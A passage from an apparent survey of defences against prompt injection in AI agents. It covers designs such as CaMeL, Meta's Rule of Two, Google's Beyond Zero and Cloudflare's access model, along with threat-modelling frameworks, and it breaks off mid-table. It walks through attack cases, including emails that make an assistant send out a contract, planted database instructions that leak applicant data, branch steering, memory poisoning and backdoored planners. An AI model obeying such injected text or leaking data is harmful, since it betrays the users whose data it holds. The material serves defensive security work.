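One rule is that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is reading. For example, the UK NCSC advises that a model that processes email from outsiders should have no access to privileged tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*.

The competitor is allowed to email the employee, but not to open the shared folder or write from the employee's account. Once the competitor's email is in the assistant's context, the assistant should lose permission to do either as well. The contract theft then fails even if the email persuades the assistant.

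Taken literally, the rule would also stop the assistant from summarising the week's mail, because the mailbox contains messages from dozens of people who are not allowed to read each other's messages. A workable version lets the assistant read everything and write a summary that only the user sees, but removes any tool that could send, delete or fetch something. To send a file afterwards, the user would have to start a new session without the emails in it.

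The other rule limits which abilities an agent has at the same time. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker can use the untrusted content to make such an agent fetch the private data and send it out. A connector for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, had all three abilities. It could read comments that anyone could post, open private code and publish changes that the attacker could see.

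Vendors usually fix these flaws by blocking the route attackers use to send data out, according to Willison. But users who combine tools from several vendors can recreate the problem, and no single vendor can fix it for them.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the warning into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of the three properties in one session, unless a person or another reliable check supervises it. Meta broadens the third property to include changing anything, so the rule covers an agent that deletes files or pays bills.

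| Property removed | What the office assistant can still do | What it can no longer do on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | Search files and send messages, using only mail from trusted senders | Summarise or answer mail from strangers |
| Private data and sensitive systems | Read enquiries in a public inbox and send standard replies | Open the employee's mailbox or the contract |
| Changes and outside communication | Summarise all the mail, find the contract and draft a reply | Send the reply to a new address |

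Most offices would probably choose the last row, because the employee can still send the reply after checking it. The first row is less safe than it looks, because a trusted colleague may forward a malicious email without noticing the instructions in it.

Meta warns that its rule does not prevent every harm. An injection can still put a false statement in a summary, and a user may approve a message without reading it. Saved notes are another gap, since Zhang and colleagues planted false memories in an agent's notes in one session, and these took effect in a later one. A designer would therefore have to treat notes from a session with untrusted content as untrusted too.

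Both rules are also blunt, because one email from a stranger restricts everything the assistant does in that session. A more precise design would track where each piece of data came from.

### How CaMeL handles a request

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning" (Debenedetti et al., 2025). In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains that it builds on his earlier proposal to divide the work between two models. One model plans and can use tools but never sees untrusted text, while the other reads untrusted text but has no tools.

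Suppose the user asks the office assistant to send the draft contract to the address in Dana's latest email. The planning model might write this program:

```
email = get_latest_email(sender="Dana")
address = ask_reader("Which address does Dana give?", email)
contract = get_file("draft contract")
send_email(to=address, attachment=contract)
```

The system handles the request in five steps:

1. The planning model writes the program from the user's request and a description of the tools. It has not seen the email.
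2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time. It fetches the email and stores it without showing it to the planning model.
3. The reading model extracts an address from the email. The interpreter accepts only an answer in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and the people who may read it. These labels are the "capabilities" in the name. The address came from the email, so it inherits the email's label.
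5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy written in ordinary code. The policy might allow the contract to go only to people who may already read it, and ask the user about anyone else.

Suppose the competitor sends an email that appears to come from Dana. Hidden text in the email cannot add a file search to the program, because the program already exists. An injection that reaches the reading model can only change the value stored in a variable (*CaMeLoT*, 2026).

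That can still allow a theft. If the reading model returns the competitor's address, a system with two models and no labels would send the contract there. Debenedetti and colleagues found this flaw in Willison's proposal, and Willison accepts the criticism. In CaMeL, the competitor fails the policy check because it is not one of the contract's permitted readers, so the interpreter stops and asks the user.

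### What CaMeL guarantees

The main guarantee is control-flow integrity. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues define this in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) as the agent being able to act only within a plan that depends on the user's request and other trusted information. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of designs with two models, reaches the same result. An injection cannot add a tool call, but it can cause a wrong answer that the plan then uses.

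This protection is much stronger than a low attack success rate. The planning model writes the program without seeing the email, so an attacker who rewords the email 10,000 times still cannot add a line to the program.

The second guarantee, about where data may go, is only as good as the policies that provide it. *SPA* (2026) points out that someone has to write a correct and complete policy for each tool. If the email policy checks the attachment but not the subject line, an attacker could get a secret out through the subject line.

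Plans can also contain choices. A program might open the contract only if Dana has asked for it, so a false email can determine whether it does. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this "branch steering" and describes how an attacker could use a fake button on a web page to make an agent take a dangerous path already in its plan.

In an extreme case, the plan lets the attacker make every choice. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL without policies on a task that told the agent to follow a file's instructions exactly. The planning model wrote a program that could call any of the tools, depending on the file's contents. The attacker then chose the tools through the file, without changing the program.

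Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's labelling. Suppose a program records that a customer is rich, then changes the record to "not rich" if the bank balance is low. CaMeL marks the record as secret only if it changes. When the balance is high, the record stays public and the program can email it to anyone. The label is wrong because skipping the change also reveals something about the balance, but CaMeL follows only the path the program takes.

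Fixing such gaps would not help with false content, such as a wrong account number on an invoice, because the labels show where the number came from, not whether it is correct.

### The cost in completed tasks

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how much planning before reading reduces task completion. They gave five models 112 tasks about industrial equipment, such as listing the sensors that could reveal an overheating compressor. A central agent divided each task among specialised agents. When every agent used CaMeL with no policies set, the share of completed tasks fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, it fell by 13.4 points.

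Most failures occurred because the agent had committed to a plan before seeing the data. An ordinary agent that finds an empty folder can look in another one, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan allowed for an empty folder. In some runs, an agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the fixed plan continued with the wrong data.

Policies can reduce task completion even more. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on 16 banking tasks, three times each. With policies off, it completed 32 of 48 runs using GPT-5.2 and 34 using MiMo-v2.5, but turning policies on reduced this to 18 with either model. The sample is small, but the drop is large enough to matter.

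In the attacked runs that finished, 5 of 622 attacks succeeded with policies off and none of 588 with policies on. The policies blocked nearly half of the useful work to stop attacks that succeeded less than 1% of the time without them. That may still be worthwhile for a bank, because these attacks were prepared in advance, and an attacker who knew that the policies were off could concentrate on payments already in the user's plan.

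In a test described in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), CaMeL completed 27.5% of tasks, and prepared attacks succeeded against it 2.5% of the time. A filtering method called PromptArmor completed 90% of tasks and let through 7.5% of attacks. The filter's results look much better overall, but Nasr and colleagues broke filters that had done even better in static tests. Control-flow integrity, unlike a filter, does not depend on recognising the attack.

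CaMeL also uses more computing than an undefended agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median task needed about 2.8 times as many input tokens with CaMeL as with an undefended agent using GPT-4o. *CapLite* (2026), which focuses on small models, measured 93,700 tokens per task for CaMeL and 28,000 for an undefended agent. The CapLite design used 17,100 tokens per task and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL. It let through none of 13,935 attacks, while CaMeL let through 20. Three other defences had completion rates 5.9 to 11.6 percentage points higher than CapLite's, but let through between 214 and 676 attacks.

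### Simpler design patterns

A company that needs an agent for one narrow job may not need anything as elaborate as CaMeL. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) sets out six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still do |
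|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Influence which listed action it chooses, through the request itself |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads any data | Change the contents of a call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get a document wrongly classified |
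| Dual LLM | One model plans, and another without tools reads untrusted text | Change what the reading model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change the values the program uses |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the step before the removal |

The map-reduce pattern would suit an assistant that collects a month's invoices for the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. An attacker could get a malicious file included, but could not make the assistant search for other files, and could have achieved as much by sending a fake invoice. Context minimisation would suit a car dealer's chatbot. The chatbot turns a customer's message into a database search for current offers, then removes the message from its context, so a demand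 for a huge discount cannot affect how it presents the results.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expected that an assistant handling email and a calendar would lose little usefulness by following a fixed plan, because its choice of actions should rarely depend on what an email says. They did not measure this, and the later results for CaMeL suggest they were too optimistic about agents in general. A fixed plan also leaves their example assistant open to some attacks. If a user asks it to answer an attacker's email, hidden instructions in that email could make it look up extra information and encode it in the reply with invisible characters, which the user would miss even after carefully checking the draft.

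These patterns work by giving up generality. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while they depend on the current kind of language model.

### Improvements since CaMeL

One improvement deals with agents that delegate to other agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up a central agent, a database agent and a notification agent, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

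The first two agents followed their plans. But the central agent pasted the summary, which contained the planted instruction, into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it planned a Slack message to Julie and an email to the attacker. The data leaked even though each agent had followed its own rules.

The fix, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two separate channels. One carries instructions and must not contain anything that came from a tool. The other carries data, which the receiving agent's planning model cannot see. In tests on five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and zero with multi-CaMeL. However, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so the test provides little evidence of how much the strongest models gain.

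*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents another improvement, COBRA, which sets limits for each branch of a plan in advance and checks web requests and tool calls against them. It blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks. Because 23 got through, it does not offer the same certainty as a plan that an attacker cannot extend.

Garby and colleagues tried to let agents complete tasks that strict policies block. Their agent, Randori, tests its program in an artificial environment before running it on real data. The program can also "endorse" untrusted data by stating in advance that it may use a particular value for a sensitive action. For example, if the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, the program can endorse the account number in that file.

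With its checks always on, Randori completed 36 of 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with policies. Computer-checked proofs show that Randori's interpreter lacks CaMeL's labelling gaps. But Randori enforced only some of CaMeL's policies, so the comparison somewhat favours Randori.

Only 2 of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, the checks block this attack, but they also block the user's real payment.

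The proofs also apply to threats from the model itself. A backdoored planning model could write a malicious program from an innocent request, and control-flow integrity would not help because the malicious action would be in the plan. But Randori's tools still check the labels before every sensitive action. If the program contains no endorsements, even a completely compromised model has to comply with the policies.

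### Beyond Zero and the SalesGenie example

CaMeL limits an agent from within the application that runs it. Google's Beyond Zero, which Valente and Zalewski published in May 2026, aims to control the actions of every person and agent in a company. Whereas BeyondCorp controlled who could open an application, Beyond Zero narrows the trust boundary to the single action by checking whether someone may perform it on a particular file or record.

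Fixed rules form a "floor" that applies to every request. In addition to these rules, an AI "reasoning engine" looks for unusual or risky behaviour and can add restrictions. It can allow an action, refuse it or issue a challenge, such as asking the user to touch a security key or get a manager's approval. In serious cases, it can suspend some or all of a user's access.

The engine uses a model of the company that other AI tools build from staff records, project assignments and document contents. These tools do most of their work in advance because employees would not wait for a long analysis every time they opened a file.

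Valente and Zalewski illustrate the design with SalesGenie, an imaginary AI agent that is allowed to read sales reports. An employee's prompt leads it to request a secret strategy document in Google Drive. BeyondCorp would confirm that the agent and the employee had valid identities and authorised machines, and let the request through.

Beyond Zero also checks the context of the request. The employee works only on financial services accounts in the Northeast and has recently tried to open other material unrelated to that work. The document is classified as "Highly Confidential", and normally only the strategy and finance teams use it. A policy requires anyone opening such a document to have a matching work assignment, which this employee lacks.

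The system therefore issues two challenges. The employee must confirm that they meant the agent to open the document, and the team that owns the document must approve. Meanwhile, a slower analysis examines the employee's recent activity. In the example, the employee fails the challenges and the system suspends their access.

The access decision here depends mainly on the rule about work assignments, which is a conventional access rule. AI classifies the document and assesses the employee's behaviour. If it had misclassified the strategy document as an ordinary sales report, the strict rule would not have applied.

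The contract theft would be harder for Beyond Zero to stop, because the employee is working on the contract and the assistant has good reason to open it. The assistant would pass the checks that stopped SalesGenie, and only the outside address would look unusual. Beyond Zero therefore seems better at catching an agent that strays outside its user's job than at catching an injection that stays within it.

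It also requires a lot of monitoring. In another of Valente and Zalewski's examples, the monitoring software flags that someone else may be using an administrator's account because the user is looking up basic questions about a system the administrator should know well. A new or forgetful administrator could behave in much the same way.

Google has published little evidence of how well the design works. The original paper presents a "vision" and reports no results. Adkins and Ramamoorthy (2026) say in *Going Beyond Zero* that early internal versions are "showing improved access abuse detection" but give no figures. They promise further papers with data from Google's own use.

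### Cloudflare's Agent Access Model

The Agent Access Model, which Silverlock describes for Cloudflare, also checks each action. It is meant to reduce what needs judging, rather than improve the judgments as Beyond Zero is meant to do. Each task gets its own temporary credential and a fixed list of permitted actions, and both expire when the task ends.

A person writes a template for each type of task. The agent can access only what the template, the person it works for and the owners of the data all allow. The software that passes on the agent's tool calls enforces these limits, and the network separately blocks connections to unapproved destinations.

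The permissions can also shrink during a task, through what Silverlock calls the Trust Ratchet. When the agent requests sensitive data, the system closes certain outbound channels before releasing the data, and keeps them closed until the task ends. This is close to an automatic version of the Rule of Two, since the agent loses outside communication as it gains private data.

Silverlock gives the example of an agent that checks a company's accounts every night. It fetches a report from a payment processor, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary for the finance team. At the start, it may also contact the processor's support desk.

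The report is sensitive, so the system closes the routes to the processor and its support desk before the agent receives the report. One ledger contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support request. The agent tries to do this, but the software blocks the attempt. The network would also block a direct connection. The agent can't hide the history in its summary either, because the summary has room only for a status and totals.

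This defence can work even if the model doesn't recognise the note as an attack, but it depends on the template. If the summary allowed free text, the agent could copy account details into it. A compromised finance channel would also expose whatever the agent posted there.

The office assistant would be harder to fit into this model. After it opened the contract, the ratchet could block outgoing mail to anyone outside the company. This would stop the theft, but also prevent the assistant from sending the contract to the client. The user would need to authorise a separate task for that and name the recipient.

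Silverlock also considers agents that serve several people. Suppose Alice may see revenue figures and Bob may not, and both use the same assistant in a shared chat. If the assistant used Alice's documents to answer Bob, it would leak them, but limiting it to what both may see would make it less useful to Alice. Silverlock knows of no widely used system that fully solves this. Like Google's paper, the Cloudflare paper describes a design and gives no results from real use.

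### Open-ended tasks

Zhu and colleagues doubted that access control would suit models, because nobody can predict what a general assistant will need. Cloudflare's design addresses this concern well for the nightly accounts check, where the same template can serve thousands of runs, but less convincingly for an assistant that might receive a different kind of request every hour.

Silverlock proposes adjusting templates according to how agents use them. The system suggests removing permissions that an agent never uses and adding one when a useful task keeps failing. A person has to approve each change. Otherwise, an attacker could repeat a forbidden request until it looked like an ordinary need, or the system could remove a permission needed only in emergencies.

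Some requests pose a problem that adding a permission would not fix. If the user says, "Do whatever Dana asks in her latest email", nobody can write the plan without reading the email. An assistant could read the email, show the user a proposed plan and wait for approval. That keeps a person in charge, but the user has to spot anything suspicious in a plan that an attacker may have influenced.

### Misleading the judge and tiring the user

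Beyond Zero could handle such requests more flexibly, since its reasoning engine can check whether an action matches what the user seems to want. Silverlock objects that an attacker can use the same text to mislead the agent and to distort the evidence the engine relies on. An email that says "Dana's company has moved to a new address" may make the competitor's address look legitimate to both the assistant and the engine.

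This objection is strong against a judge that can override a rule, but weaker against Beyond Zero's basic arrangement, in which the AI mostly adds restrictions on top of a fixed set of rules. An attacker who fools the judge still has to satisfy those rules. But Valente and Zalewski expect mature versions to remove some challenges when the AI classifies a situation as safe, and a misled judge would then weaken the protection.

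Most of these designs also rely on a person to decide cases the rules can't settle. If an assistant asks for approval 30 times a day and one request in 10,000 is malicious, the user would see a malicious request once every 333 working days on average. Silverlock compares these approval requests to a Windows feature that asked for confirmation so often that users stopped paying attention.

Debenedetti and colleagues list user fatigue among CaMeL's limitations. Willison adds that even experts get tired, and mentions Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

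Systems can ask for approval less often and give people better information when they do. A prompt that reads "Send this message?" gives the user little information. A system that tracks sources could instead show that the contract is about to go to an address that appears only in an email received this morning. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think such tracking could make human checks more effective, though they give no measurements.

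### An extension or a new model?

Almost every part of these designs is older than generative AI. Hardy wrote about capabilities in 1988, and Denning published a theory of controlling information flow in programs in 1976. Least privilege is older than both. Cloudflare's temporary credentials use existing internet standards. In this sense, engineers are extending conventional security, and the results are better than Zhu and colleagues expected.

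The assumptions behind the controls have changed more. Ordinary access control trusts an application to act for its user once the user has logged in. These designs assume an attacker may already be directing the part of the application that chooses the actions. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) likewise says traditional controls "must evolve", because a valid credential does not determine which actions an agent may take.

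The new designs also need information that most office software does not record. A file server checks whether an employee may read the contract. CaMeL also checks where the recipient's address came from, and Cloudflare's model checks which task the request belongs to and what the agent has already read. A company has to build or buy software to track this information, because tightening the settings on its file server won't provide it.

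This can fairly be called an extension if a security model is defined by its controls, but there is good reason to call it new if the model is defined by what it trusts. The second definition matters more to a team about to install an assistant, because the team would otherwise give it the employee's full permissions and assume a valid login was enough.

These controls also cover only part of AI security. They limit which files an agent opens, whom it contacts and what it changes, but they do little to stop a jailbroken chatbot from writing instructions for a weapon, because the harmful result is the text itself, which the chatbot can produce without any tools.

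## Adapting threat modelling to generative AI

Before a company chooses between these controls, it must work out what could go wrong with its own assistant. Security teams usually diagram the system and check each part against a list of threats. Both steps are older than generative AI, and researchers disagree about how much either needs to change.

### Data-flow diagrams and STRIDE

A data-flow diagram shows how information moves through a system. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, describe its four basic elements, which are easy to find in the office assistant:

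- External entities are people or systems outside the application, such as the employee and anyone who emails the employee.
- Processes do something with data. The assistant is one, and so is the mail server.
- Data stores keep data, as the mailbox and the shared folder do.
- Data flows connect the other elements. One runs from the mailbox to the assistant.

Analysts then draw trust boundaries across the flows and look for threats to each element. Microsoft's STRIDE, which security teams have used for over 25 years, names six kinds of threat:

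- Spoofing is pretending to be someone or something else.
- Tampering is changing data or code without permission.
- Repudiation is denying an action when nobody can prove who did it.
- Information disclosure is exposing data to someone who should not see it.
- Denial of service is making a system unavailable.
- Elevation of privilege is gaining abilities that nobody granted.

An analyst who knows conventional security but little about language models would find some threats to the office assistant this way and overlook others.

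| Threat to the office assistant | STRIDE category | Would STRIDE find it? |
|---|---|---|
| A thief signs in with an employee's password | Spoofing | Yes |
| An intruder alters the contract in the shared folder | Tampering | Yes |
| An employee denies sending a file, and no log exists | Repudiation | Yes |
| A wrong setting lets all staff read the contract | Information disclosure | Yes |
| A flood of huge attachments overloads the assistant | Denial of service | Yes |
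| An email makes the assistant send out the contract | Elevation of privilege | Only if the analyst knows about prompt injection |
| Poisoned training data gives the model a backdoor | Tampering | Only if the analyst knows about data poisoning |
| The assistant approves a contract from the absent manager's account | Spoofing | Only if the analyst counts the model as a possible source of harm |
| The assistant summarises a contract wrongly, and the employee signs it | None | No |

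Prompt injection is easy to overlook. The competitor sends the email from a real address and nobody alters it on the way, so an analyst who checks that data flow for spoofing and tampering finds nothing wrong. The attack does fit elevation of privilege, since the competitor gains the use of the employee's permissions, but an analyst would look for it there only if they knew that text can direct a model.

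The wrong summary has no category because STRIDE is a list of things attackers do, and this harm needs no attacker.

STRIDE also missed threats in ordinary software. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite an earlier study by Scandariato and others, which found STRIDE fairly slow and prone to leaving threats out. If STRIDE misses a threat in an AI system, that is therefore weak evidence that AI needs a new method, unless the reason for the miss is specific to AI.

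The placement of trust boundaries may be one such reason. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) applies STRIDE to every element of a healthcare assistant and divides the system into eight zones. It treats data that crosses between zones as a possible attack path, but assumes that data moving within a zone is secure "due to mutual trust". This assumption saves a lot of work, but an analyst studying the office assistant could easily repeat the perimeter model's mistake on a smaller scale by putting the mailbox and the assistant in the same zone. The analyst would then never examine the step in which the competitor's email reaches the model.

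### Two catalogues of attacks

Analysts can look up unfamiliar attacks in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attackers' goals, techniques and possible countermeasures for AI systems. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its catalogue for conventional systems. According to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, version 5.1.0 contained 84 techniques in November 2025, up from 66 a month earlier, and version 5.4.0 followed in February 2026.

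ATLAS now has monthly releases. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that a project with 16 companies added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and expanded coverage of agents. The project also added a filter that separates emerging threats from mature ones, which should help small teams that cannot study every threat.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation, publishes a much shorter list of the ten leading risks for LLM applications. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the top three in the August 2026 edition are, in order, prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, which rose from sixth place. Excessive agency means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires.

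The ranking rests mostly on expert opinion. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* explains that a community vote counted for 75% and a collection of 7,714 real incidents for 25%. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP attributes this to security teams working hard to stop injections, so that few successful ones reach public databases. That may be true, but the count would also be low if injections were rarer than experts fear, or if victims often failed to recognise them. Misinformation, which needs no attacker, ranked among the top threats by number of incidents.

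In December 2025 OWASP published a separate list of agent risks, including memory poisoning, tool misuse and rogue agents. OWASP (2026) links the new LLM list to the agent list and to ATLAS, so an analyst can start with a broad risk and look up specific techniques.

The healthcare study used catalogues and a diagram together. It took attacks from ATLAS, added important entries from OWASP and some conventional threats, and then looked for where in the diagram each could happen. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), a study of the same assistant, sorts the resulting threats into three families: conventional threats such as stolen passwords, attacks on the trained model, and "conversational" threats such as prompt injection. A hospital's existing security team could handle most of the conventional threats without learning about AI.

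A catalogue can fill gaps in an analyst's knowledge, but it takes time to search, and much of it will not apply to a given system. Researchers have therefore tried to build the most important AI threats into the threat modelling method.

### Changing STRIDE's categories

*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) keeps the six STRIDE categories and gives them new meanings. Tampering becomes the poisoning of data or models, and elevation of privilege becomes "alignment bypass", which means getting past a model's safety training. Information disclosure becomes model inversion, in which an attacker recovers training data by querying the model repeatedly. Spoofing becomes the impersonation of a trusted model service, repudiation becomes the inability to trace an output to its source, and denial of service becomes the exhaustion of computing resources. A 2021 method by Mauri and Damiani is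 also called STRIDE-AI.

These new meanings point analysts towards attacks they might not know about. But they are narrower than the originals, so an analyst who used only them could miss ordinary problems. A stolen contract, for example, is clearly information disclosure but has nothing to do with model inversion.

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by keeping the original categories and adding a seventh, "A", for attacks specific to AI agents, including prompt injection, the poisoning of an agent's context or memory, and unsafe use of tools. This list would at least prompt an analyst to ask about injection. But the new category covers very different problems, and a team would still need to know what to look for under it. Many attacks would also fit two categories. For example, an injection that leaks a file belongs under both "A" and information disclosure.

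Bandara and colleagues also automated the analysis. Several image-reading models examine a system diagram and list threats, and another model combines their lists. The team trained these image-reading models on about 1,200 artificial examples. Before training, one model found only prompt injection in a sample diagram. After training, it also found context poisoning and unsafe tool use.

The paper calls the results accurate but supports this only with sample outputs and training curves, and it doesn't report the rate of correct or missed threats. The curves also showed signs of overfitting, so the models may do worse on new diagrams than on the training examples. Because of this weak evidence, ASTRIDE's automation is harder to recommend than its threat category.

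### A separate list for the model

In *PHANTOM-B*, Shostack (2026) argues that STRIDE should still cover the entire system, and adds a second list for the parts that contain a language model. Each letter of the list's name is a prompt for the analyst. Shostack also argues that ordinary data-flow diagrams can include language models without new symbols.

| Letter | Threat | Example in the office assistant |
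|---|---|---|
| P | Prompt injection | An email tells the assistant to send out the contract |
| H | Hallucination: output that conflicts with facts, mathematics or common sense | A summary gives a payment date that is not in the contract |
| A | Anthropomorphization: treating the model as a person with intentions or feelings | The designer expects guilt to keep the assistant from leaking a secret |
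| N | Non-explainability: nobody can establish why the model gave an answer | The assistant invents a plausible reason for sending a file |
| T | Training issues: bad training data, whether accidental or deliberate | The model contains a backdoor |
| O | Over-reliance: accepting output because checking it costs time or effort | An employee signs a contract after reading only the summary |
| M | Missing security engineering: neglecting ordinary protections | The team launches the assistant without reviewing who can open the shared folder |
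| B | Biases: skewed output that the model's makers have passed on to its users | The assistant marks some customers' complaints as less urgent because of their names |

The list covers the wrong summary that STRIDE missed, under both hallucination and over-reliance. This is its main advantage over ASTRIDE, whose extra category is still about attacks.

Anthropomorphization is the most unusual entry because it is a mistake designers make about the model. Shostack warns that telling a model not to do something may not work as it would with a person, and wonders whether it could make the behaviour more likely. In the UK AI Security Institute's reruns of the Mythos 5 incident, an explicit ban prevented most but not all attacks, so an instruction can help a great deal, but designers should not rely on it alone.

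Shostack deliberately leaves defences out of PHANTOM-B, because he thinks they change faster than the threats. The list is meant only for organisations that use a language model, not those that train one. Shostack rates it easy to learn and use, but reports no trial in which teams found more threats with it than with another list.

The threat catalogue an organisation needs also depends on its role. *Strategy for threat modeling AI*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, distinguishes between companies that train a model, run a downloaded one, or call one over the internet. It recommends a risk analysis by the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning for training, and describes ATLAS as better suited to the other two. A company that calls a model over the internet can't inspect the training data, but it has to consider what each request reveals to the provider. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and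 colleagues, 2025), a review of 198 papers, likewise classifies threats by how an organisation uses its model, and notes that every such system also inherits the threats of ordinary software.

### Starting from assets

STRIDE and the lists derived from it start with kinds of attack. Asset-centred threat modelling starts with what an attacker could gain control of. Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), in *Threat Modeling for AI*, developed a version for AI at the chipmaker Intel. An asset is anything valuable that needs protection, such as a training dataset, a model or a user's prompt. The method works as follows:

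1. List the assets at each stage, from collecting data to running the finished model.
2. For each asset, record what an attacker could do with it, such as read it, change it or add to it.
3. For assets that come from another company, write down what an attacker might have done to them earlier, with reasons for trusting or distrusting the supplier.
4. Describe each known attack as a set of capabilities that the attacker needs.
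5. Compare the two. An attack is possible only if the attacker could obtain every capability on its list.

In the paper's example, an attacker who wants to use a backdoor must both add material to the training data and control what the finished model receives as input. The attacker does not need to read or change the existing training data, so protecting that data against theft and alteration would not be enough.

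For the contract theft, the comparison might look like this:

| What the competitor needs | Why it is available |
|---|---|
| To add text to the assistant's context | Anyone can email the employee |
| To have the assistant read the contract | The employee is allowed to open it |
| To receive what the assistant sends | The assistant can email any address |

These are the three conditions in Willison's "lethal trifecta". All three are normal features, so according to the analysis, the theft is possible even if no program contains a flaw.

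Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues contrast their method with working through ATLAS one attack at a time, which makes a team re-examine its product for each new attack. With their method, the team compares new attacks with the list of capabilities it already has. A hardware engineer could also record that an attacker might briefly change a model's weights, even if the engineer doesn't know which AI attacks that would allow.

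The method still depends on someone having already described the attack, and a wrong assumption in the first three steps affects every later comparison. The riskiest assumptions concern models from other companies. The Intel team suggests that a well-known producer or a widely used model may deserve more trust. Reputation is reasonable evidence of careful work, but it doesn't prove that a model has no backdoor. The paper applies the method to a document-search system but does not measure whether the method finds more threats than STRIDE. It recommends combining the two.

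### Layers and agent-specific threats

MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) is a Cloud Security Alliance framework for modelling threats to systems with one or more agents. It divides a system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem. *AAGATE* (2025), which describes a platform for supervising agents, adopts MAESTRO because STRIDE often misses risks that cross layers.

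The contract theft crosses three layers. The email arrives through data operations, the model's response belongs to the foundation model layer, and the agent framework carries out the tool calls. Dividing the attack by layer can help a large company decide which team should handle each part.

However, it is not always obvious which layer a threat belongs to. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets agents make payments, had to set its own rules. It assigns a threat to the model layer only when the threat depends on how the model behaves. A change to a tool's description can belong to any of three layers, depending on what it affects. Two teams with different rules could therefore produce different lists for the same system.

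ATFAA, the Advanced Threat Framework for Autonomous AI Agents, instead starts with what makes an agent different from a chatbot. Narajala and Narayan (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*, describe nine threats in five groups:

- Attacks on the agent's reasoning can steer a single decision or gradually change its goals.
- Attacks on memory plant false information that affects later decisions.
- Attacks on its actions misuse tools or waste computing resources.
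- Attacks on trust use a false identity or exploit people's faith in the agent's advice.
- Attacks on oversight flood reviewers with trivial alerts or hide who was responsible.

The memory threat includes what Narajala and Narayan call a belief loop. Suppose a security agent's memory contains a false note that a certain kind of login is harmless. The agent ignores such a login, records that decision, and later treats the record as further evidence. Correcting the original note may not be enough, because the agent has stored other notes based on it.

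The framework assigns each threat to at least one STRIDE category. The belief loop counts as tampering and information disclosure, and flooding the reviewers counts as denial of service. This is a good argument that STRIDE can still classify agent threats, but it doesn't show that STRIDE would help anyone discover them. Few analysts considering "denial of service" would think of a tired manager approving requests without reading them.

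Seven researchers and practitioners reviewed ATFAA, but Narajala and Narayan describe it as mainly theoretical and call for tests against real agents. Its ratings of each threat's likelihood and harm are therefore informed guesses.

### A field study in one company

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues ran one of the few tests of such methods on a working system. In June 2025 they searched for research on threat modelling and narrowed 337 papers to eight that described suitable methods. They then tried three of these methods on a small or medium-sized company's email-processing system.

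The system reads emails and PDF attachments from customers and produces market reports for them. It resembles the office assistant in that language models process text from outsiders alongside customer records. The researchers analysed four AI-assisted processes and the data that flowed in and out of them. They used these methods:

- The AI-as-a-Service framework lists STRIDE threats for four groups of assets: data, models, processes and their environment.
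- ADMIn looks for attacks on datasets, models and inputs.
- ThreatFinderAI is a software tool that adds AI assets to the diagram and draws on ATLAS and another OWASP catalogue.

To compare them, the researchers checked which categories of OWASP's 2025 list each method covered.

| Category in the 2025 list | Rank in 2026 | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
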